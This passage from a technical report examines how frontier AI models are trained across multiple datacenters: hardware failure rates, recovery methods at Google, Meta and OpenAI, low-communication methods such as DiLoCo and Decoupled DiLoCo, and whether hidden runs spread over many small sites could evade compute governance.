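Microsoft says a Fairwater rack has just over 14 terabytes of pooled memory, so the model would fill roughly 82 racks, with about 5,900 GPUs. Epoch AI allows 196 kilowatts per rack, including cooling, which would bring the total to 16 megawatts. With 10 bytes per parameter, the minimum would be 51 racks and 10 megawatts.

The floor rises in proportion to the size of the model, and for smaller models it is very low:

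| Parameters | Memory at 16 bytes each | Racks | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 16 terabytes | 1.1 | 0.2 MW |
| 2 trillion (Llama 4 Behemoth) | 32 terabytes | 2.3 | 0.4 MW |
| 72 trillion | 1,152 terabytes | 82 | 16 MW |

A real site would need more than this, because the figures exclude working memory. During training, chips have to keep intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them. The space these take depends on how many tokens the chips process at once. Developers can save some of it by discarding results and recalculating them when needed, which takes extra computation.

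Even with a generous allowance for working memory, the minimum site size is 82 racks, far smaller than any site in the table of current sites. A site that size could hold the 72-trillion-parameter model but would contribute very little to training it. Epoch AI's design has 51,000 racks, so a company would need about 620 sites of 82 racks to finish training in the same 100 days. The smallest site in the design has around 1,530 racks, nearly 19 times the minimum. A developer could use even smaller sites by splitting one copy of the model between them, as Avraham and colleagues did over the internet with a much smaller model.

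## Keeping a multi-site run going

Large sites contain so many chips that hardware failures are frequent. In a synchronous run, a failed chip at one site stops the other sites too, and a slow chip slows them down.

### How failures add up

If one chip causes an interruption every M hours on average, and chips fail independently, then N chips cause one every M / N hours. Developers rarely publish the numbers needed to work this out. An exception is Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, who report on a job at Meta with about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs per server, the usual number, each GPU accounts for one interruption every 9.5 years. That sounds very reliable, but it adds up quickly:

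| GPUs in the run | Average time between interruptions |
|---|---|
| 8 (one server) | 435 days |
| 1,000 | 3.5 days |
| 32,000 | 2.6 hours |
| 100,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 5 minutes |

The job on 32,000 GPUs was interrupted about nine times a day but still spent 95% to 97% of its time on effective training. Each interruption must therefore have taken up roughly five to eight minutes.

Bigger jobs also take longer to restart. The network software has to reconnect all the GPUs, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 of them and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal one. Even after a lot of work to speed this up, Meta's engineers needed up to ten minutes to restart a run on 100,000 GPUs. A run with three times as many GPUs has failures three times as often, and each failure wastes more time, so the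 total time lost grows faster than the number of GPUs.

### Google's remedies

Google's methods all depend on the single controlling program that *Gemini* describes. This program can detect which chips are falling behind or producing abnormal results and send new instructions to all the others. *Gemini 2.5* reports that this design made two of Google's newer repair methods relatively simple to build.

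The compiler, which turns the training program into instructions for the chips, schedules in advance when each piece of the gradient is sent, so the length of a step hardly varies. This probably makes slow chips easier to spot, since a delay stands out more when steps normally take the same time.

Each chip in a superpod connects directly to its neighbors in a three-dimensional grid, so when one breaks, a spare has to take its place in the grid. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) explains how the optical switches make this possible. The switches use tiny mirrors to redirect light between racks of 64 chips, so if a machine fails, they can replace its rack with a spare from anywhere in the superpod.

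Without the switches, a superpod of Ironwood, Google's 2025 chip, would need all 2,304 of its host computers to work at the same time. If each worked 99.9% of the time, all would be working at once only about 10% of the time. With the switches, the superpod can run four jobs of 32 racks each and still have 16 in reserve.

A spare chip is useful only once it has a copy of the model. The conventional method is to save the model to storage at intervals. After a failure, every chip reloads the last saved version and repeats the steps since then. Gemini Ultra's run instead recovered from the copies in the chips' memory. The team says this raised goodput, the share of time spent on useful training, from 85% to 97%, even though Gemini Ultra ran on far more chips than Google's earlier models.

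### Faults that don't stop the run

A defective chip can also produce a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. Data parallelism spreads the error to every campus. In the earlier example with two campuses, the gradients 0.14 and 0.21 combined to 0.17. If a faulty chip at campus A turned 0.14 into 14, both campuses would update that parameter with 8.09 instead, and the run would continue. Meta's engineers found a case in which 32 neighboring parameters, out of 2 trillion, suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

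The Gemini Ultra team expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two. To find the cause, the engineers made the whole system deterministic, meaning the same step on the same data always gives exactly the same result. If they ran a step twice and got different results, a chip had to be at fault. They also tested idle machines for defects before the run needed them.

On earlier large runs, finding the faulty machine could take many hours. Engineers had to stop the run while they looked, then go back and repeat many steps that might have been corrupted. For Gemini 2.5, the controlling program immediately repeats any suspicious step and compares checksums (short fingerprints of each chip's intermediate results) to see where the two attempts differ. This usually identifies the faulty chip within a few minutes.

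The program replayed about 0.25% of the steps in that run, and 6% of the replays confirmed a hardware fault. That is about one confirmed fault per 6,700 steps. If a step took five seconds, which fits Jeff Dean's "few seconds", Google was finding corruption about every nine hours, far more often than every week or two. The run may have used more chips, and one bad chip may have failed several times before the program removed it. But some of the increase probably comes from better detection, in which case earlier runs may have had errors that nobody noticed.

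Replaying a step on the same chips can only catch intermittent faults, because a chip that makes the same mistake every time will pass. Google has since added checks to the hardware. Ironwood chips can test their own arithmetic units, and they repeat a random sample of operations when part of the chip would otherwise be idle. According to Jouppi and colleagues, repeating operations has caught defective chips that passed every other test.

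### Continuing with fewer chips

Hardware failures interrupted the training of Gemini 2.5 several times an hour. Waiting for healthy replacement machines would have taken ten minutes or more each time, so four failures in an hour would have left the chips idle for at least 40 minutes.

To keep the run going, Google's controlling program drops the *slice*, or group of chips, that contains the fault and reorganizes the rest, which takes tens of seconds. Training then continues at about 97% of normal throughput until the slice is working again.

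The published figures are consistent with each other. *Gemini 2.5* reports that 93.4% of the time was spent computing and that about half of the rest went to these reorganizations. That half is about two minutes per hour, enough for four 30-second interruptions. The other half went to rare cases in which the method failed.

Jouppi and colleagues compare the 93% goodput with 97% for the smaller Gemini Ultra job. By the older definition of goodput, the 93% would be only about 89%, so the wasted share rose from 3% to about 11%. Broken hardware caused only part of that waste. More than a third came from repeated steps. Suspected corruption accounts for very few of these, and researchers apparently ordered most of them while debugging the model itself.

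### What GPT-4.5 took

OpenAI has not published a goodput figure for GPT-4.5, but its engineers described the work involved in a recorded conversation. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes with quotations, covers much of it. The project began about two years before the conversation, when the team knew that a big new cluster was coming. Preparing for training took about a year and included several very large trial runs. For the last six to nine months of that year, the people designing the model worked closely with those building the computing system. One speaker said GPT-4.5 took "hundreds of people" and almost all of OpenAI's effort.

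The software changes included a new approach to what Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, called "state management". He presumably meant how the system stores and restores the parameters, the running averages and the run's place in the data.

The team started the run with unsolved problems. Failures were frequent at first, partly because the hardware was new, and became much rarer as the engineers learned how it behaved. Training was also much slower than planned. In the passages Lockwood transcribed, a speaker recalls that the estimated time to completion was once something like two years. Fixing a few of the problems during the run sped up training greatly and made finishing realistic.

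One bug caused a crash only once every hundred or every thousand steps, which a less careful team might have put down to bad luck. There seemed to be several separate problems, and the engineers voted on the most likely cause. The explanation with the fewest votes was correct. The fault was in the function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, a widely used open-source library. OpenAI mostly runs its own code for such operations and uses PyTorch only in unimportant cases, but one of these relied on a part of the library that few others use. A single fix removed all the symptoms. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes the symptoms as silent errors rather than crashes, and the bug may well have caused both.

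Some of this effort came from doing it for the first time. OpenAI could now retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people, according to Weights & Biases. But Tootoonchian did not think the same system could scale up another tenfold. For that, he wanted fault tolerance designed together with the model, and a network that would handle its own failures without involving the training program.

### Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs

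Meta has explained its solution in much more detail than Google or OpenAI have. Salpekar and colleagues tested it on 98,304 H100s in four neighboring buildings, training a model with several trillion parameters. They divided the GPUs into 12 replicas of 8,192, each inside one building.

If a GPU fails, its replica goes offline for repair and the other 11 continue. This is hard with NCCL, Nvidia's standard communication software, because it fixes the set of participants at the start and has to reconnect all of them if one leaves. Meta wrote its own all-reduce, in which CPUs track which GPUs are taking part while the GPUs move the data, and it was about as fast as Nvidia's.

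The repaired replica then has to catch up, because the others kept training without it. Suppose replicas A, B and C are about to start step 100, while D still has the model from step 96.

1. While A, B and C calculate their gradients for step 100, D copies the model as it stood after step 99 from their memory.
2. In the all-reduce, D contributes a gradient of zero and receives the total from the other three.
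3. All four make the same update and begin step 101 with identical copies.

D never has to redo the steps it missed, because the model it copied already includes them.

When the engineers deliberately shut down a replica, the remaining GPUs sat idle for about three minutes. The system waited for one of those minutes before treating the unresponsive GPUs as failed. A software bug added 45 seconds. Equipment that protects the power supply from sudden changes added another 45, because all 98,000 GPUs had stopped drawing full power at once. Salpekar and colleagues have fixed the bug and found a way to avoid the power delay, which should reduce the stall to about a minute and a half.

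Bringing the replica back caused a second stall of about 100 seconds. The two stalls total nearly five minutes as measured, or about three with the fixes, so the engineers' three-minute figure for the whole process seems to assume that the fixes work. They estimated that a 100,000-GPU run has a failure every 18 minutes. At that rate, their method would raise effective training time from 44% to 80%, or to about 72% with the stalls they measured.

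The gain also depends heavily on the failure rate. The job on 32,000 GPUs implies a failure every 50 minutes at this scale, not every 18. Both could be right if the larger cluster was newer and less reliable, but the difference matters:

| Time between failures | Every GPU waits 10 minutes | Meta's method, with a 3-minute stall |
|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 44% | 80% |
| 50 minutes | 80% | 93% |

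If anything, the middle column overstates how well a conventional run does, because it leaves out the training steps that the run must repeat after reloading a saved copy.

Meta loses a twelfth of its computing power (about 8%) whenever a replica is offline, while Google loses about 3% when a slice is offline. Smaller replicas would reduce Meta's loss, but memory limits how small they can be. The engineers settled on 10 to 20 replicas.

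The amount of data in each step changes as replicas leave and return, so the method might also have harmed the model. The test on 98,000 GPUs was too short to show whether it did. In experiments on 256 GPUs, the engineers trained models on 500 billion tokens and removed up to three replicas at a time, in some cases for 4,000 steps. The results fluctuated for a while but ended up indistinguishable from those of an undisturbed run. This is encouraging, though the models had only 3 billion active parameters, about a thousandth the size of the model in the large test.

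### Scale, new hardware and distance

Most of this work would have been necessary even if all the chips had been at one site. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions in Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs. The most common causes were GPU memory, at 23%, and other devices inside the servers, at 18%. Memory would not fail more often if some of the servers were in another building. Network switches and cables caused only 5% of the interruptions.

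New hardware is another cause of failures that doesn't depend on distance. Lockwood (2026) points out in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that frontier runs often used some of the first GPUs off the production line, along with equally new processors, network cards and protocols. Rare faults that testing had missed then first appeared during training. This matches OpenAI's experience of many early failures. A developer willing to train on chips that had been in use for a year would avoid much of this trouble.

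If the fiber between two sites breaks, at least one site loses contact with the controlling program, and neither can get the other's gradients. Both can wait, or one can continue alone, but if both continued, they would end up with two different models. Meta's software could prevent this, because the replicas report their progress to a shared service and those furthest ahead count as healthy. But Meta's engineers tested the loss of one replica, not of a building or the cable to it. Google's 97% throughput likewise applies to a localized fault, whereas losing one of two equal sites would remove half the chips.

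A broken link might still waste little training time. Suppose two equal sites lose contact for 12 hours during a 100-day run. If both wait, the run loses 0.5% of its time, and if one carries on alone, it loses about half as much. Gemini 2.5's training run spent 6.6% of its time not computing. Two sites that both waited out every break would need a 12-hour outage almost every week to lose that much. These estimates assume that the software handles the break cleanly, which may be the hard part.

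The published figures are too limited to separate the effects of scale and distance on goodput any more exactly. Between PaLM 2 and Gemini Ultra, Google increased the number of chips, went from one site to several and changed its recovery method, so nobody outside Google can say what Gemini Ultra's goodput would have been at a single site. The fall from 97% to about 89% for Gemini 2.5 is also hard to attribute, because the chips were of a new type and the distances are unknown. Jouppi and colleagues describe training in "multiple regions" at over 90% goodput, but the report they cite for this mentions only multiple datacenters.

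Tootoonchian mentioned GPT-4.5's new state management and its move to several clusters together, but didn't say how much of the change came from using several clusters rather than from the size of the run. The PyTorch bug had no obvious connection with the number of clusters.

Scale may eventually make strictly synchronous training impractical, whether the chips are in one datacenter or several. At the failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a run on ten million GPUs would be interrupted every 30 seconds, which is about how long Google's method takes to recover from an interruption. In OpenAI's conversation, one speaker expected a run of that size to be "semi-synchronous", and another thought that its parts would not all need to communicate with each other.

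## Training with far less communication

Google DeepMind has worked on semi-synchronous training since 2023, when its researchers introduced *DiLoCo*, short for Distributed Low-Communication. Copies of the model at different sites train independently for dozens of steps before they exchange anything. This requires so little bandwidth that ordinary connections between datacenters may be enough. If the method works for frontier models, dedicated fiber becomes harder to justify.

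### How DiLoCo works

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) describes a run with M replicas that start with the same parameters and exchange data every H steps.

1. Each replica trains for H steps on its own data, in the usual way.
2. It calculates how far each of its parameters has moved since the last exchange and sends these changes to the others.
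3. The training program averages the changes from all M replicas.
4. An *outer optimizer* treats the average as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared model.
5. Every replica replaces its own parameters with the shared ones and starts again.

Suppose a parameter has the shared value 1.00. After H steps, replica A has moved it to 1.10 and replica B to 1.04. The average change is 0.07, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 1.07 in both replicas. The outer optimizer scales the average change and adds part of the movement from earlier rounds, so a parameter that has been rising for several rounds may go up by more than 0.07. In early experiments at DeepMind, this method produced a much better model than plain averaging.

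The list of changes has one number per parameter, so it is as long as a gradient. A synchronous run sends a gradient at every step, while DiLoCo sends its list every H steps, which cuts the average traffic by a factor of H. In the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model with 9-second steps, each exchange takes 16 terabits. That averages 1.8 terabits per second for a synchronous run and 74 gigabits per second for DiLoCo with H = 24.

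But the basic method still sends all 16 terabits in one burst, and the chips have to wait for most of it. Charles and colleagues simulated training the largest Llama 3 model with the chips computing 95% of the time. Synchronous training needed 324 gigabits per second and DiLoCo with H = 100 needed 34, so the required bandwidth fell about tenfold rather than a hundredfold. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, avoids the burst by dividing the model into fragments and exchanging them at different steps, and the replicas continue training while a fragment is in transit.

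### Why the replicas drift apart

With DiLoCo, the replicas have the same parameters after each exchange, so they calculate gradients for the same model only at the first step. Each replica then updates its parameters using different text, and the models diverge. After H steps, the changes that suit one replica's model may not suit the average of all the models.

The replicas diverge more than one might expect. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026) at Google DeepMind and Google Research found in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that the changes from different replicas are almost at right angles to each other. If M movements of length R are at right angles, their average has length R/√M. With four replicas, the shared model moves half as far as each replica did, and with 16 it moves a quarter as far. Some of this cancellation is probably useful, because it removes noise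 from the particular text each replica saw. But adding replicas also changes how the model learns, so developers have to adjust the outer optimizer to compensate.

### The penalty for more replicas

Charles and colleagues measured the effect on models with 35 million to 10 billion parameters, trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter with H = 30. They compared DiLoCo's *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, with that of synchronous training. A positive number means DiLoCo did worse.

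| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.2% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty grows with the number of replicas. Up to 2.4 billion parameters, it shrinks steadily as the model gets bigger, which would be very helpful for frontier training if it continued. Results from the two largest models suggest it may not. With four replicas, the penalty was 0.26% at 2.4 billion parameters and 0.29% at 10 billion. The formulas the researchers fitted to the smaller models imply that, at 10 billion, four replicas should have beaten synchronous training by about 0.4%.

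Imperfect settings may explain part of the gap, because the researchers used formulas to choose the learning rate and batch size for the two largest models instead of searching for the best values. The formulas also underestimated the loss of the synchronous 10-billion-parameter model by about 3%, so they aren't accurate enough to predict differences of a few tenths of a percent, let alone for a model a hundred times larger.

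With a single replica, DiLoCo saves no communication but still does slightly better than ordinary training because of its outer optimizer. A company with one large site could also train this way, so single-replica DiLoCo is arguably the fairer baseline. At 10 billion parameters, two replicas match that baseline and four do 0.5% worse.

Even a small percentage increase in loss takes a lot of extra computing to undo, because loss falls so slowly as models grow. According to the formula for synchronous training, loss is proportional to N^−0.095, where N is the number of parameters. To make up for the 1.1% penalty with eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters, a developer would need a model about 12% larger, trained on 12% more text, which takes about 25% more computing. Making up for the 0.29% penalty with four replicas at 10 billion parameters would take about 6% more.

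Some of the other results are more favorable to DiLoCo. Training on up to 16 times as much text, as developers of commercial models often do, didn't noticeably change the comparison for up to four replicas. Exchanging less often, with H as high as 300, increased the loss, but by less for larger models. DiLoCo also works best with larger batches than synchronous training does, and the ideal batch grows by about 27% with each doubling of replicas. A developer can therefore use more chips at once before larger batches become wasteful.

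### Decoupled DiLoCo

Basic DiLoCo still makes every replica wait for the slowest one at each exchange, and a broken replica can stop the run. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes that wait. It divides the chips into *learners*, each of which independently trains a full copy of the model. A program called the *syncer*, which runs on ordinary processors, keeps the shared model.

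The Decoupled DiLoCo Team divided the model into 24 fragments and exchanged one per step, so each fragment is exchanged every 24 steps. The syncer collects the current fragment from the learners that are ready, and can proceed with just one. If there is time to spare, it waits briefly for more learners, a delay the team calls the *grace window*. It then combines their changes, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text, and sends back the updated fragment. Each learner continues training until the fragment arrives, about two steps later, and then replaces its own version with the updated one.

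A learner that stops briefly can resume with slightly outdated parameters. One that is gone for longer copies the model from a healthy learner while the others keep training.

A test on two generations of Google's TPU chips shows why the grace window matters. The slowest of eight learners ran 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added more variation in speed. When the syncer waited for all eight, goodput was 84%. When it waited only for the first, goodput rose to 100%, but the average score on image benchmarks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With the grace window, goodput was 100% and the score was 37.0.

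The team also made the syncer average the lengths and directions of the learners' changes separately, so the shared model moves about as far with 16 learners as with two. In a test with 16 learners, applying this to most of the model raised the average image score from 28.2 to 33.6. That was still below the 37.6 scored with eight learners, so the correction removed only part of the penalty for using more learners. The team suggests that larger models and more training text would help, but reports no results for more than 16 learners.

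### What Google simulated and what it measured

Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, presents four main results, two of them from simulations.

| Result | Synchronous training | Decoupled DiLoCo | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth needed across eight datacenters | 198 gigabits per second | 0.84 gigabits per second | Simulation |
| Goodput with frequent hardware failures | 27% | 88% | Simulation |
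| Average benchmark accuracy | 64.4% | 64.1% | Real training |
| Training over 2 to 5 gigabits per second | More than 20 times slower | About as fast as at one site | Real training |

The bandwidth figures are for a 5-billion-parameter model that takes one second of computing per step, with the chips computing 95% of the time. The 236-fold reduction has three causes. Exchanging one of 24 fragments at each step reduces the bandwidth by a factor of 24. Each exchange can also overlap with more computation than in synchronous training, which adds a factor of about 2.5. Sending the changes as 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers adds the remaining factor of four. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, this compression raised the loss by only 0.09%, while 2-bit numbers raised it by 32%. The synchronous run used 16-bit numbers, and at that precision Decoupled DiLoCo would need 3.3 gigabits per second,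 a 60-fold reduction.

The goodput comparison is less fair, because the 27% is for a synchronous run that stops completely whenever a chip fails. Synchronous training reached 58% in the same simulation when it could drop the broken slice and continue, as in Gemini 2.5's training. Decoupled DiLoCo still did far better, because a failure interrupts only one learner. As a rule of thumb, a run with eight learners has the same goodput as a synchronous run with an eighth as many chips.

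Both figures also assume 1.2 million chips that each cause one interruption a year, or one every 26 seconds across the system. In Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs, each GPU caused one only every 9.5 years on average. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would cause interruptions about as often as 126,000 do in the simulation. In the nearest simulated case, with 150,000 chips, the figures are 98% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 88% for synchronous training that can drop slices. But Google's chips may fail more often than Meta's. If Gemini 2.5's run had four interruptions an hour on 2 to 20 pods, each chip caused one every six months to five years on average.

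The accuracy figures come from real models based on Google's open Gemma 4 design. They appear to be the 5-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens, with simulated hardware failures in the Decoupled DiLoCo run. The 0.3-point difference is probably noise, since the synchronous runs' image scores varied by more than that. In shorter runs, Decoupled DiLoCo's image scores were 2.1 points lower at 5 billion parameters and 0.9 points lower at 9 billion, while its text scores were marginally higher at both sizes.

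The 12-billion-parameter run is the only one of the four that tested real distances. The team spread eight learners across the United States, with three in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. At 16 bits per parameter, a full exchange for this model is 192 gigabits, which takes 38 to 96 seconds at 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Exchanging one twenty-fourth of that takes 1.6 to 4 seconds, which is short enough to overlap with training. The run was therefore about as fast as one with all the learners in the same datacenter. The team calls its comparison with synchronous training "somewhat contrived", because nobody would attempt a large synchronous run without first arranging more bandwidth.

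### How far this is from a frontier model

The 12-billion-parameter model was about a thirty-fourth the size of the largest Llama 3 model and less than a hundredth the size of Llama 4 Behemoth. The run showed that the communication worked. However, the team reported only the run's speed and not the model's quality, so the run doesn't show whether the model was as good as one trained synchronously.

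The best evidence on quality comes from the 5-billion-parameter models. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so each of these models took about 3 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 2.5 took 1,700 to 17,000 times as many. The team ran its real experiments on thousands of chips and simulated the million-chip systems. Outside Google, Lidin and colleagues have trained a larger model, Covenant-72B, over the internet with a variant of DiLoCo, but it has 72 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as the largest Llama 3 model.

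No public statement seems to connect a released Gemini model with Decoupled DiLoCo. Google says it trained Gemini Ultra and Gemini 2.5 synchronously. Douillard's announcement doesn't mention Gemini. It calls synchronized training "highly effective for today's state-of-the-art models" and presents the new method as preparation for future models. In July 2026, *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) still described the method as research. Google could have used it internally without saying so, but the published results don't suggest that it has.

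### Whether companies still need dedicated fiber

If the method works at frontier scale, bandwidth will no longer be a serious obstacle. For the 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, exchanging one of 24 fragments per step would take about 10 terabits per second, even at 16 bits per parameter. A single fiber pair can carry that, and Epoch AI planned for 120 pairs. A company could lease one pair in an existing cable instead of digging a trench for a new one.

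But Epoch AI's network, including amplifiers and transceivers, would add only about 1% to the cost of the datacenters and racks. If DiLoCo needed 1% more computing to reach the same quality, the extra computing would cost nearly as much as the network. That much extra computing lowers the loss by only about 0.05%, according to the formula of Charles and colleagues. Experiments on models a thousandth the size can't rule out a penalty that small, which a synchronous run over fast fiber doesn't have.

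The same reasoning could eventually favor Decoupled DiLoCo because it tolerates failures. In a run with millions of chips, synchronous training may lose far more than 1% of its time to them. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team says that saving bandwidth was not its primary objective, and a company that adopts the method to survive failures might still want high-bandwidth fiber. For example, when a learner returns after a long absence, it must copy the parameters and the optimizer's running averages from another site, which is three times as much data as the parameters alone. For the trillion-parameter model, sending these 48 terabits within 24 steps takes about 220 gigabits per second on top of the normal 74. More bandwidth also leaves more time for the grace window, so more learners can contribute to each update.

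Low-communication training is most useful where nobody has reserved bandwidth. In another experiment, the team started training a 2-billion-parameter model with four learners and temporarily added twelve more, as if idle chips elsewhere had become available. The run finished in 62% of the usual time, with similar benchmark scores. Synchronous training with the same extra chips took 80% of the usual time, because it spent longer adding the new learners and exchanging data with them. Miller expects the method to supplement very large clusters but not replace them, since the most tightly connected training still needs enormous sites.

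Companies have kept investing in long-distance networks since Google published the method. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reported in November that Google, Cisco and the chipmaker Marvell were pursuing networking across regions. A company that already has the fiber, as Microsoft does, would save little by giving up its dedicated network, and its most expensive training runs would then depend on a method that nobody has publicly shown to work at that scale.

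## How this differs from many small hidden sites

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have connected a few sites or clusters, or announced that they could, and had no reason to hide them. Governments that want to restrict AI training have to worry instead about a forbidden run spread over hundreds of sites, each too small to attract attention. Kryś and colleagues call this *compute structuring*, a name that recalls the crime of dividing a bank deposit into amounts too small to report.

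| | What the companies have done or announced | Hypothetical hidden run |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Two to about a dozen, where anyone has given a figure | Hundreds |
| Power per site | 137 to 636 megawatts of IT power at the Google and Microsoft campuses in the earlier table | About 10 megawatts or less |
| Links | Dedicated fiber, up to 400 terabits per second for Microsoft's network | Ordinary connections, or special fiber to every site |
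| Memory | Room for several copies of a very large model | Possibly too little for one copy |
| Staff | Shared among the buildings of a campus | Needed at or near every site |
| Repair | Spare chips and technicians close by | Spares and technicians spread thinly |
| Legal access to fiber | Open contracts and permits, and cables the company already owns | The same contracts and permits, without revealing their purpose |
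| Secrecy | Unnecessary, since the companies advertise the sites | Essential at every site until the run ends |

Repairs are easier at a few large sites than at many small ones. If the 3.7 million GPUs in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design failed at the same rate as those in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, there would be an interruption about every 80 seconds, regardless of where the GPUs were. That is about 46 a day at each of 23 campuses, where the crew would have spare parts nearby, or about one a day at each of 1,000 sites. Not every interruption needs a technician, but an operator with 1,000 sites would have to either keep people and spares at all of them or leave chips broken until someone could get there.

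The operator would also need the right to use somebody's fiber. An outsider can learn from each permit or lease where a site is and that it moves a lot of data. This obstacle would be more serious for a private developer than for a government that controls its telephone companies.

### Dividing a 10-gigawatt run into 1,000 sites

Epoch AI published its inputs, so anyone can recalculate its design for smaller sites. Suppose a developer kept the 72-trillion-parameter model, the chips and the synchronous method, but built 1,000 sites of 10 megawatts instead of 23 sites averaging about 435 megawatts.

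1. A rack takes 196 kilowatts, including cooling, so each site has room for 51 racks.
2. The network ports on a rack carry 28.8 terabits per second. Those of 51 racks add up to about 1.5 petabits per second. Each site has two neighbors on the ring, and a link to each at 6 petabits makes 12.
3. A rack has 13.8 terabytes of memory, according to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, so the site has about 0.7 petabytes. A full replica of the model takes 1.15.
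4. Each site needs 236 switches at $21,599, or about $5.1 million. The total rises from about $120 million for 23 sites to about $5 billion for 1,000.

| | Smallest site in the 23-site design | One of 1,000 sites | Needed at each site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks | 1,530 | 51 | 84 to hold one replica |
| Port capacity | 44 petabits per second | 1.5 | 12 |
| Memory | 21 petabytes | 0.7 | 1.15 |

Making a site smaller barely reduces the data it has to send. A 10-megawatt site would do about one forty-third of the work of an average site in the original design, but it would still have to send nearly a full gradient at each step.

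The shortage of ports alone would not rule out training across many small hidden sites. If the sites exchanged data while computing, each link would need only about 360 terabits per second. Two such links would use half of a site's ports, which would be tight because the racks need the same ports to exchange data with each other. The switches for all 1,000 sites would cost about $300 million.

The shortage of memory is harder to get around. Even at the lower figure of 10 bytes per parameter, the model needs 720 terabytes, slightly more than the site has, before counting the intermediate results of training. The developer would have to change the design, either by choosing a smaller model or by splitting every copy between sites.

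Synchronous training also needs every site at every step, unless the software can continue without the missing ones. If each site were working and reachable 99.9% of the time, all 23 would be available together about 98% of the time, but all 1,000 only about 37%.

Epoch AI points out in a note that the synchronous design can't simply be split across many small sites, because 1,000 or more sites would need different ways of handling bandwidth, per-hop delays, switch costs and hardware limits. It adds that very small datacenters have few advantages, except perhaps that they are easier to hide.

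Even that advantage is doubtful at 10 megawatts. Each site would have the computing power of about 9,300 H100s, close to the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable. They also cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 datacenters above 10 megawatts, so another 1,000 would be conspicuous.

### Smaller models and less communication

The calculation rules out one design for one enormous model, but not smaller runs, and Google's practice gives some support to those who worry about them. Epoch AI estimates that each pod that trained Gemini 2.5 needed about 9 megawatts, and the pods only had to exchange gradients. Scher and Thiergart were therefore right that such a run doesn't fundamentally need one huge site. But Google used perhaps 2 to 20 pods, not hundreds, and probably kept them on large campuses.

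*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 review of proposals for controlling AI chips, warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training runs physically. It adds that limits on network speed probably wouldn't help for long, because newer, low-communication training methods need much less bandwidth.

The point about bandwidth is largely correct. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the 72-trillion-parameter model would need about 10 terabits per second at each site instead of 6 petabits. The ports on 51 racks could carry more than a hundred times that, but an ordinary 10-gigabit business line would take 80 minutes to send each fragment, and a new one is due every 5 seconds. Stronger compression and less frequent exchanges would narrow the gap, but nobody has tried them on a model close to this size. Google's test across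 four regions showed that a few gigabits per second can be enough for models of a few billion parameters.

The memory problem remains, because every learner still has to hold a full copy of the model. The evidence also covers far fewer than hundreds of learners. In the simulations in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, goodput with 2.4 million chips rose from 40% with one learner to 86% with 16, but neither those results nor the paper's experiments on model quality go beyond 16 learners.

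Using a large number of learners would probably reduce the model's quality. The learners' changes are almost at right angles to each other, so if that pattern held, the average of 1,000 changes would be about one thirty-second as long as a single learner's change. Google's correction for this recovered only part of the lost quality at 16 learners, and nobody has published results for 1,000.

Another difficulty is that a hidden operator might have to take whatever chips and connections it could get. *GeoMesh* (2026), a paper on training between distant regions, notes that most low-communication systems assume identical groups of chips. With uneven hardware, the faster groups wait for the slower ones. In the paper's comparison, one method that let the faster groups go ahead without waiting produced 11.7% worse perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) after the same amount of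 training. *GeoMesh* proposes its own remedy, which is an incentive to stress the problem, and Google's grace window dealt well with learners that differed in speed by 18%. The two results suggest that uneven hardware is a nuisance that good engineering can reduce.

Rahman modelled training across many small sites and found that efficiency falls steeply as the number of sites grows, but not enough to rule out evasion. The model extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 replicas, so the real efficiency losses could be larger or smaller.

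### Reinforcement learning over long distances

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining, the initial training on text. Many separate *workers* can attempt tasks, while a central *learner* uses the results of these attempts, called *rollouts*, to improve the model. The workers send the learner text and receive updated parameters, but never exchange gradients. A worker only runs the model, so it needs about two bytes of memory per parameter instead of the 16 needed for training.

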